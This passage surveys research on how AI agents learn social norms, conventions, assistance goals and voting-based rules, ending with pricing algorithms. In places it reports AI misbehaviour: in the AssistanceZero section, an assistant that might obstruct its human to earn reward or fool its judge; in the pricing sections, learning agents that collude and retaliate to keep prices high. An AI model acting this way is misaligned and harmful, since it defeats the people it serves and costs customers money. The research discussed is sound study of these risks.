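One example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system that copied only the useful steps would make good arrows but break the community's rules.

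In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the members of a group have to decide whether to stay in it. Each interaction has a possible victim and a bystander. If the bystander is the type who punishes, a would-be offender obeys the rule, and otherwise the offender breaks it. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the offender obeys and loses 1 if not. Leaving aside the costs of enforcement, membership is therefore worthwhile if more than half of the members punish. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it from experience. A member whose beliefs amount to having seen α punishers and β non-punishers puts the chance that the next bystander will punish at

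α / (α + β).

Silly rules add interactions in which nothing is at stake but that still reveal whether the bystander punishes. Suppose 80% of members are punishers, but a false rumour has left one member as pessimistic as if it had seen two punishers and four non-punishers. It estimates that 2/6 of members, or 33%, are punishers. In a group without silly rules, one more interaction can raise this estimate to at most 3/7, or 43%, and the member may leave. If nine out of ten interactions involve silly rules, the member will see ten bystanders for every important interaction. Typically eight of them will be punishers, which raises the estimate to 10/16, or 63%, and makes staying worthwhile.

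Silly rules also help a group learn sooner that it has too few punishers. In simulations with groups of 100, groups with many silly rules that took few points to enforce survived false alarms about the number of punishers better than other groups, and broke up sooner when the number really had fallen too low. The points lost do have to be few, because punishers lose some in every interaction, silly or important, to show that they are punishers. If they lose 0.02 points each time and there are nine silly interactions for each important one, they lose 0.2 points per important interaction. At that rate, the simulated groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

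In this model, members can learn from silly rules whether others enforce the rules, whereas in the berry world silly rules give agents practice at enforcing them. Both effects are reasons for AI systems not to dismiss a human rule just because it seems pointless. People may be using it to judge whether a newcomer will respect the rules that matter.

### Learning a norm by predicting punishment

In the berry world, the program itself marked the offenders. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left it to the agents to develop a norm. Every agent can see a public record of each occasion when one agent could have punished another, what the would-be punisher saw, and whether it punished. From this record each agent trains a classifier, Ψ, which estimates the probability that the group would punish what the agent now sees.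 The agent's reward then includes an extra term:

- +α if it punishes and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish

In most of the experiments β was twice α. This gives agents a motive to punish whatever they expect the group to punish. They don't need to know each other's rewards, which makes the method easier to extend to people. For example, human drivers can't continuously report how satisfied they are, but both they and self-driving cars can honk at bad driving.

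One test uses a field with red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and often turns grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting, and which colour.

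Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier devoted an average of more than half the field to one colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. They did not punish noticeably more often, so the improvement came from how they used punishment.

The method can also lock in a bad norm. If agents plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn this pattern. The agents then earn extra reward for punishing anyone who fails to plant blue, so planting red gets them punished. Some groups settled on blue, even though a field of red would have doubled the reward per berry for half of the agents and left the others no worse off. The classifier learns only what the group punishes, so it can't detect whether a different norm would be better for the group.

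The public record also counts it as approval when an agent is close enough to punish and doesn't. People who were too slow or too frightened to object to an AI system would count as approving of it, and people with no means of punishing it would not appear in the record. An agent trained this way could learn the norms of powerful people and treat them as norms that everyone shares.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop updating the classifiers partway through training. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution-cleaning game, the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell, possibly because once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as forbidden.

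A frozen classifier cannot adapt when a group's norms change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a similar danger in training robots on text that illustrates a society's norms. For example, children's stories from even ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that guidance favouring judgement over fixed rules should cope better with change, at least in principle. However, judgement is harder to predict and evaluate.

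### Language models form conventions without a leader

The agents in the berry worlds had to learn everything from scratch. Language models have already learned a great deal about human customs, but a group of them can still develop its own. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a game about conventions, which, unlike norms, hold without punishment.

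In the game, 24 copies of a language model meet in random pairs, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both copies gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy can see its own last five interactions but is not told that it belongs to a group. Even so, every group came to use a single letter. This happened within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested and took longer for the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

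Some letters were more likely to win than others, although all should have had an equal chance. In a version with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is not significantly different from chance. By their third interaction, they chose it 56.3% of the time. All 40 groups of the closely related Llama 3 settled on M, although that model also had no significant first-move preference.

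The bias came from how the models reacted to failure. When a copy of Llama 3.1 chose M while its partner chose Q, then chose Q while its partner chose M, it went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. Testing one copy with every possible history would also have revealed the bias, because it was present in each copy's reactions. But the number of histories grows so quickly with more options that such a test soon becomes impractical.

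Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. The smallest share of these agents that could convert the whole group was as low as 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67% for Llama 2. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Groups gave up a letter more easily if the model had a collective bias against it, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned such a letter even without any added agents.

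So a single stubborn agent could correct a bad convention or introduce one. These exact thresholds probably don't apply to today's agents, because the models were old, each group was made up of copies of one model, and nothing depended on which letter the group chose. None of the groups included people.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models' training data may have let them recognise the game and predict that it would end in agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models, when asked, described a game against one partner in which the best strategy was to stick with the first letter that worked. If the models had followed that strategy, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised ending also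 wouldn't explain why a committed minority could overturn an established convention. The reply is a good answer to the claim that the models were reciting a known result, though it doesn't rule out subtler effects of training data.

### Can a newcomer tell a rule from a habit?

An agent that joins an existing community has to find out which of its members' behaviours are required. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room*, with a small Gemma 3 model as the newcomer and two GPT-5 nano agents as the community. The community discusses difficult exam questions and has a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning. The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can see that reasoning, so it has an incentive to learn the rule. Wynn and colleagues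 used 48 arbitrary rules that the newcomer was unlikely to know from training.

Newcomers that could only look back at their last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a Claude Sonnet model replaced the small one. They did much better with an added module, in which a model studies the community's messages and edits the newcomer's draft to fit in. The module's benefit depended heavily on the type of rule and the model it used.

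Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule required a certain symbol, and the habits were using a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The module inferred that all four were required. In general, the better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more it copied the habits. Modules designed to detect what the community punished copied the habits somewhat less, but still copied them.

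Copying everything is a reasonable precaution when it has no downside, and young children often do it too. But children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. To test whether the models would too, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers kept copying, which left less room for the answer or the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the module, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

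A newcomer could in principle leave out one behaviour at a time and see whether the other agents still respond. With four suspected rules, this would take only four messages. In a human community, though, it would mean deliberately breaking rules, and people may hold earlier violations against the newcomer, whereas these agents judged each message separately. People also punish inconsistently and for several reasons at once, so their rules are likely to be harder to learn than the ones in this test.

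### What the group enforces, or what people could agree to

Even an agent that learned a community's norms perfectly would learn the bad ones along with the good. How serious this is depends on what norms are for.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people can live together despite lasting disagreements because they have ways to settle or prevent conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the idea that the members of a society share some deep goal and disagree only through misunderstanding. What is appropriate varies with the setting, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent.

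Leibo and colleagues define a norm by how people react to behaviour. Behaviour is normative if a customary pattern of approval and disapproval, shared widely among strangers, encourages it. People can state some norms as rules, including laws, but cannot fully put others into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues model human decisions as pattern completion, in which the brain continues a situation in a way that past experience makes likely, much as a language model continues a text.

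If this is right, developers may not need to write down a complete goal for an AI system. Safety researchers once worried about how to specify a reward that makes a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Leibo and colleagues point out that language models can already distinguish the two, and that people can simply tell a model to behave as a human janitor would. They also suspect that the search for a single goal to align AI with could lead one group to impose its values on others.

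But they acknowledge that the same social pressure can sustain bad behaviour. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking of preferences alone cannot show that a society made progress when it rejected slavery. An agent that knew only what its community punished could not recognise that progress either. In a slave-owning society, it might learn to punish anyone who helped a slave escape.

Contractualism instead judges right and wrong by what the people affected could agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats everyday rules as stored results of this kind of reasoning. A rule may come from asking what would happen if everybody did the same thing, or from imagining what the parties would agree to if they could bargain. An agent can return to that reasoning when circumstances change, such as when an emergency is over and an "emergency vehicles only"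 sign may no longer serve a purpose.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' field, an agent that reasoned this way would reject blue, because red is better for half of the group and no worse for the rest. It would still have to choose between red and green, on which the two halves disagree, so contractualism does not avoid disputes about fairness. Contractualism does give weight to objections from people who cannot punish anyone, but how much depends on the imagined bargain. If the parties bring their real bargaining power to it, the weak will again get little. The agent must also judge what others would accept, and it may judge in its own favour if its interests are at stake.

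The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project that draws on both approaches. Psychologist Sydney Levine and cultural evolution researcher Michael Muthukrishna plan to place language-model agents in lifelike simulations and test which mechanisms from human societies help them cooperate. Because bad norms can also last, they will judge the norms that emerge against explicit standards of fairness.

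They also plan to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four leading models changed their moral judgements in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. The order in which an agent reads the arguments does not affect what people could agree to, so when a model's judgement changes with the order, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

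## Agents trained on what people want and vote for

An agent that learns what a group punishes can miss the wishes of people who cannot punish anyone. Training can instead reward an agent for achieving a person's goal or winning people's votes. This gives the agent a reason to treat people well even if they cannot retaliate, but only if the training includes their wishes and represents them accurately.

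### Why an unsure agent watches first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of the assistance game. It is a Markov game in which a person and a robot both receive the same reward,

r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start. The robot knows only how likely each value of θ is, and has to learn more from what the person does. It does not take over the person's tastes. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person without wanting any itself.

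In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If the robot acts without watching the person, it can expect 45 points from making 90 of either item, and it gets 50 points from making both. Now suppose it watches first, and the person makes whichever item is worth more. If the person makes two staples, θ must be below one half, so its average is now one quarter, and making 90 staples is worth 90 × ¾ = 67.5 points on average. That is 17.5 points more than the robot could expect without watching, so it is better off waiting for this evidence, or asking a question, as long as doing so loses it fewer than 17.5 points. A robot programmed to be certain that people want paperclips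 would expect no benefit from waiting or asking.

The person also has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Making two staples earns 1.02 points but misleads the robot into making 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns only 1 point, but the robot then infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The teaching and the learning both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them.

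This works only if the person and the robot interpret each other's actions in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best joint strategies assume the two have coordinated perfectly in advance, which a real person and robot cannot count on.

The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. The method also removed the need to assume that people act perfectly rationally. Even so, researchers mostly stayed with small grids and at most about ten possible goals.

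### A building assistant in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much larger problem. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the blueprint, which could show any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both gain a point whenever either one places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

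To train an assistant, they first needed a simulated person for it to practise with. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant, and compared several ways to model a builder:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
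| Reinforcement learning with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained only to maximize reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The clone, which was trained to imitate people, predicted their actions best, but its small errors accumulated and made it build too slowly. The researchers chose piKL, a method from Diplomacy that balances scoring well against staying close to human play. Assistants trained with a model that only maximized reward did worst when paired with other models of people.

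Their assistant, AssistanceZero, adapts the method behind the chess and Go program AlphaZero:

1. A neural network reads everything both players have done so far and estimates how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house.
2. It also predicts what the person will do next.
3. A search tries out possible sequences of actions, drawing the person's replies from these predictions, and scores each sequence by its average reward over the possible houses.
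4. Training moves the network toward the actions that the search preferred, and corrects its predictions using the real house and the person's real actions.

If the assistant is 70% sure that a location should hold stone, for example, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it earns −0.2 on average, so the assistant does better to wait or work on something it is more sure of, such as digging out the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the rest of the house.

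Ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO failed at this task. Most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes that motive, since a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

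They then compared AssistanceZero with two imitators. One predicted a builder's next action and took it when confident, much as autocomplete does. The other had further training on recordings of the human assistant. With the piKL builder, these two placed 2% to 3% of the house and saved the builder about 5 actions out of 245. AssistanceZero placed 26% and saved about 65.

In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the better-trained imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest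 of the extra blocks.

The study was small, and it does not show that assistance games work better than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test that method because it is hard for a rater to judge whether a single step left was more helpful than a step up. They instead compared AssistanceZero with a model trained to imitate a human assistant. That model had only nine sessions to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise with its simulated builder as much as it needed.

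During training, the program also had the blueprint and could score every block against it. People's real wishes seldom come with a blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large set of task descriptions, having one model play a user with a given task, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would see only the conversation, so it would have a reason to ask questions. Because the judge would have the real task description, the assistant would not be rewarded for fooling the simulated user, but it would still be rewarded if it fooled the judge.

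### One agent for several people

An agent cannot share a single reward function with people who want different things. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot watches everyone act, then tries to maximise a welfare function, such as the sum of their rewards. Each person wants the best result for themselves rather than for the group, so each has a reason to mislead the robot.

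Suppose a robot sets the temperature of a shared office to the average of what two people ask for. Ana wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so honest requests lead to 22. But if Ben asks for 28, the average becomes 24, which is what he wants. Ana can then ask for 12 to bring it down to 20, and Ben can respond by exaggerating further. Fickinger and colleagues showed that some standard methods of learning from demonstrations are vulnerable to this kind of exaggeration, and that a person can quickly calculate the most effective one. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than a day by sending it extreme messages.

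A theorem by Allan Gibbard limits what designers can do about this. Ideally, each person would have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Gibbard proved that any procedure with this property must restrict the outcome to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by giving people's demonstrations real consequences. If Ben had to work in a room at 28 degrees while the robot was learning, he might ask for 24 after all. Let β be how much the results of a person's own choice matter relative to those of the robot's choice. If every outcome is worth a whole number of points, up to M, then a person who lies loses at least β points and gains at most M, so honesty is best whenever β > M. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote among three people with three options, a person could gain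 by lying for one third of the possible preferences at β = 0 and for one ninth at β = 1.

However, β falls as the robot does more, so the remedy is weakest for the long-running agents that matter most. In an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note that people put less weight on their own demonstrations the longer the robot will act afterwards. If an agent will manage an office for ten years, for example, Ben has a good reason to put up with a hot week.

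### Democratic AI

A vote between two options is one of the exceptions to Gibbard's theorem. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used such votes to train an agent that divides money among people.

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where everyone receives 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players. Koster and colleagues started with three rules for dividing the fund, based on well-known ideas of justice. The table shows what each rule would pay if the rich player put in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in all 4 of theirs, making a fund of 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins.

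| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin put in, so contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions did not rise. In the example, the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, and would also lose coins by putting in all 10.

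To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues repeated a four-step loop:

1. **Record people.** They collected games from several thousand people under various rules.
2. **Simulate them.** They trained neural networks to predict how much each player would contribute next. They also needed simulated voters, and found that people's votes depended most on payouts relative to their starting coins. If p is a player's payout in each round divided by that player's coins, added up over the ten rounds, the chance of voting for rule A over rule B is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(p_A − p_B))).
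3. **Train the referee.** An agent learned by reinforcement learning to divide the fund in whatever way won the most simulated votes.
4. **Test it on new people.** New groups played under the agent's rule and under a rival rule, then voted. Their games supplied data for the next round of training.

According to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the researchers chose the agent's training opponent by holding a tournament among rules that mixed the three principles, and the liberal egalitarian rule won.

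The agent learned a rule that was close to liberal egalitarian but paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. The agent had no memory, so it responded only to the current round and could not track individuals or penalize them for earlier rounds. This also made the rule simple enough to describe.

People played ten rounds under each rule before voting, and they voted without knowing who had designed the rules. They then played four more rounds under a rule chosen at random, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

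| Rival | Votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained with "rational" simulated players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The agent narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but not where starting coins were most unequal (47.4% of the vote, not reliably different from a tie). The human referees had about an hour of practice and earned £2 per vote. They were more reluctant than the agent to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had.

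The "rational" players in the fourth comparison adjusted their contributions to raise their own immediate earnings rather than imitating people, but voted by the same formula as the others. A referee trained with them learned to pay mostly the three poorer players. This failed with real people because the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. The two referees did about equally well when all players started with equal coins, so a realistic model of people mattered when the starting amounts were unequal.

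### What protects the outvoted player?

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority benefit at a minority's expense. They consider this risk less serious in their game because the poorer players are in the majority, as they usually are in real economies.

The problem could also arise elsewhere, because training for votes rewards an agent for taking more from people whose votes it has already lost. Under the voting formula, a player whose relative payout is 5 points lower under the new rule than under its rival has a 0.1% chance of voting for the new rule, so taking another point from that player loses almost no votes. If all players have the same number of coins, the agent could give that point to an undecided player and raise that player's chance of voting for the new rule from 50% to 80%.

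The rich player had only one vote in four but held 10 of the 16 starting coins, with 2 for each of the others, and could refuse to put them in. The failure of the rule trained with rational players shows that this threat worked. So the agent's restraint toward the outvoted player depended at least partly on that player's ability to retaliate by withholding coins, and a minority with nothing to withhold would lack this protection. Koster and colleagues suggest changing what the agent maximises, much as laws protect minorities from majority votes. For example, designers could forbid any rule that leaves a player with less than they would get under equal shares.

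### Managing a shared resource

Several of the same researchers later trained an agent to manage a resource that people could use up. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends if the pool runs out. If the manager hands out all 200, the players can keep at most about 57 between them without shrinking the pool, because the 143 they return grow back to 200.

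The comparison rules gave player i

w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/C,

where R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what the player returned in the last round and C is what everyone returned. At w = 1 all players get the same, so each can rely on the others to refill the pool. At w = 0 they get units in proportion to what they returned. A player who returns nothing then gets nothing, has nothing to return in the next round, and is out of the game for good. This works like grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma.

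As in the earlier study, the researchers trained simulated players on games played by people and then trained the manager with them. This time the manager could remember earlier rounds, and its reward was the total that the players kept, not their votes. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four people played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each rule. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in what players kept, and 0 means everyone kept the same amount.

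| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned by the agent | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the first two rules mostly because everyone ended up with little. Players kept about 150% more in total under the agent than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three.

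The agent was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. If a player returned nothing, the agent usually stopped giving that player units for one to five rounds, then made a more generous offer to get the player to start returning units again. This resembles the forgiving versions of tit-for-tat. Players seemed to learn to work with a later version of the agent. When groups played three games in a row, the total they kept rose from the first game to the third with this version, but fell under the proportional rule.

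Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the agent by setting w = (R/200)²². With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. It falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so shares then depend mostly on what each player returned. This rule did about as well as the first agent and produced less inequality. A second agent, retrained on the new data, earned players more than the simple rule, but again with more inequality.

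People clearly preferred the simple rule to the agent that earned them more. They found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers explained how the rule worked but told the agent's players only what it aimed to achieve. Still, people may not vote for an agent that maximises their earnings.

Maximising the total can disadvantage people who have little to give. Suppose a manager gives 10 units to a player who returns the sustainable share, about 71%. The player keeps 2.9 units, and the pool recovers the full 10. A player too ill to return anything keeps all 10, but the pool recovers none of them. By the fourth round, the first player has kept more than the second from the same 10 units. The agent therefore has a reason to be generous to the second player only when the pool is nearly full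 and extra returns would go to waste. Everyone in this study could choose to contribute, so bringing them back into the game helped the total. It is unclear how the agent would have treated someone who could not contribute.

### One person's goal or a majority's vote

In an assistance game, an agent serves one person and has no interests of its own. This is a strong form of cooperation, but the agent considers other people only as far as that person cares about them, so an assistant that shares a landlord's goal would help raise the rent as readily as it would help fix the roof.

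Extending the game to several people lets designers choose a welfare function that protects whoever is worst off. But they then have to compare how strongly different people want things, and people can exaggerate. A vote between two rules avoids both problems because people state only which rule they prefer. For the same reason, the vote doesn't show whether a rule would ruin someone or slightly annoy them. To fix this, designers need to know how much each person stands to lose, which gives people a reason to exaggerate again.

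Both methods also depend heavily on their simulated people. Training finds whatever earns the most reward in the simulation, even if it does so by exploiting the simulation's mistakes. The simulations are likely to be least accurate for people who seldom appear in the data. Koster and colleagues recruited players for both studies from Britain and the United States, and say the shared-resource results may not apply elsewhere.

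Tests with new people can reveal such mistakes if the effects appear quickly. In the investment game, people could try two rules in under half an hour and then choose between them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar methods for designing auctions and taxes. But the effects of a tax policy can take years to appear, and people cannot easily try a rival policy before they vote.

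## Pricing algorithms that learn to cooperate against customers

Shared goals and votes give people some influence over what an agent learns. But a company that trains an agent to set prices usually rewards it only for profit, so customers affect its reward only through what they buy. If the agents of rival companies learn to cooperate with each other, the result is collusion, and customers pay higher prices.

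### A prisoner's dilemma between two shops

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period both sellers set a price at the same time. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first seller is

e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / ( e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1 ).

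The 1 at the end stands for people who buy from neither. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge about 1.92. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, the formula would give them the following profits per 100 potential customers:

| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.6 |
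| **Charge 1.47** | 36.6, 11.8 | 22.2, 22.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the sellers solve it by keeping prices high. The table leaves out the effect on the 100 customers, of whom 94 buy something at the lower price and only 73 at the higher one. Economists measure customers' gain by how much more they would have been willing to pay. By that measure, customers lose about 39 points at the higher price, while the two sellers together earn about 23 more.

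### How simple algorithms learned to keep prices high

Each seller in the simulation used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), which say how much profit it can expect in the long run from charging price a when last period's two prices were s. After each period it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1−α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ π + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

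where π is the profit it has just made, s′ is the new pair of prices, α sets the speed of learning and δ = 0.95 is the discount factor. The algorithm chooses prices at random to begin with, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. The algorithms could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit). Markets with two sellers reached 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and averaged 85% over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment. Markets with three sellers reached 64%, and those with four reached 56%.

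The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. The first algorithm kept its price low too, and the two then raised their prices back up together. Most of these price wars ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable for the first algorithm in more than 95% of cases, and reduced its long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average.

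Retaliation followed by forgiveness is the reciprocity that sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms never learned grim trigger, probably because they experiment. An algorithm that experiments will eventually cut its price by accident, and grim trigger would then keep both sellers' profits low permanently. Customers can respond to a high price only by not buying, so the sellers stop raising prices near the monopoly price.

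### Would this happen outside a simulation?

Naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, so whether pricing algorithms collude may depend on how they learn. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in commercial pricing, and cites work in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises the view of other critics, who blame imperfect exploration and argue that the algorithms never find out that lower prices would be profitable.

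Training is also slow. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes.

The price wars are the best answer to the first objection, because an algorithm that had merely failed to discover price cuts would have no reason to punish them. When the researchers made the algorithms short-sighted (δ = 0.35), so that future punishment hardly mattered, the profit measure fell to 16%. It was also low when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so could not retaliate.

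The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. A company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals, the measure dropped from 85% to about 20%. Like the Hanabi players with their private codes, each pair had learned its own way to coordinate. The new pairs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a faster, more modern method that can reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months if sellers set prices every five minutes. However, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of those runs. In the others, a seller could typically have gained a few hundredths of a percent from such a cut.

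Customers pay the same whether high prices come from punishment or from poor exploration, but the remedy depends on the cause. More experimentation might fix poor exploration, but it would not necessarily stop algorithms that have learned to retaliate.

### German petrol stations

Companies rarely disclose what pricing software they use, so evidence from real markets is scarce. But Germany's petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time since 2013, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017.

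In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to infer which gas stations had adopted pricing algorithms by looking for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe the four signs they used: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these had their sharpest shift within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

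Stations that buy new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, since head offices may subsidise it for reasons unrelated to any one station. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

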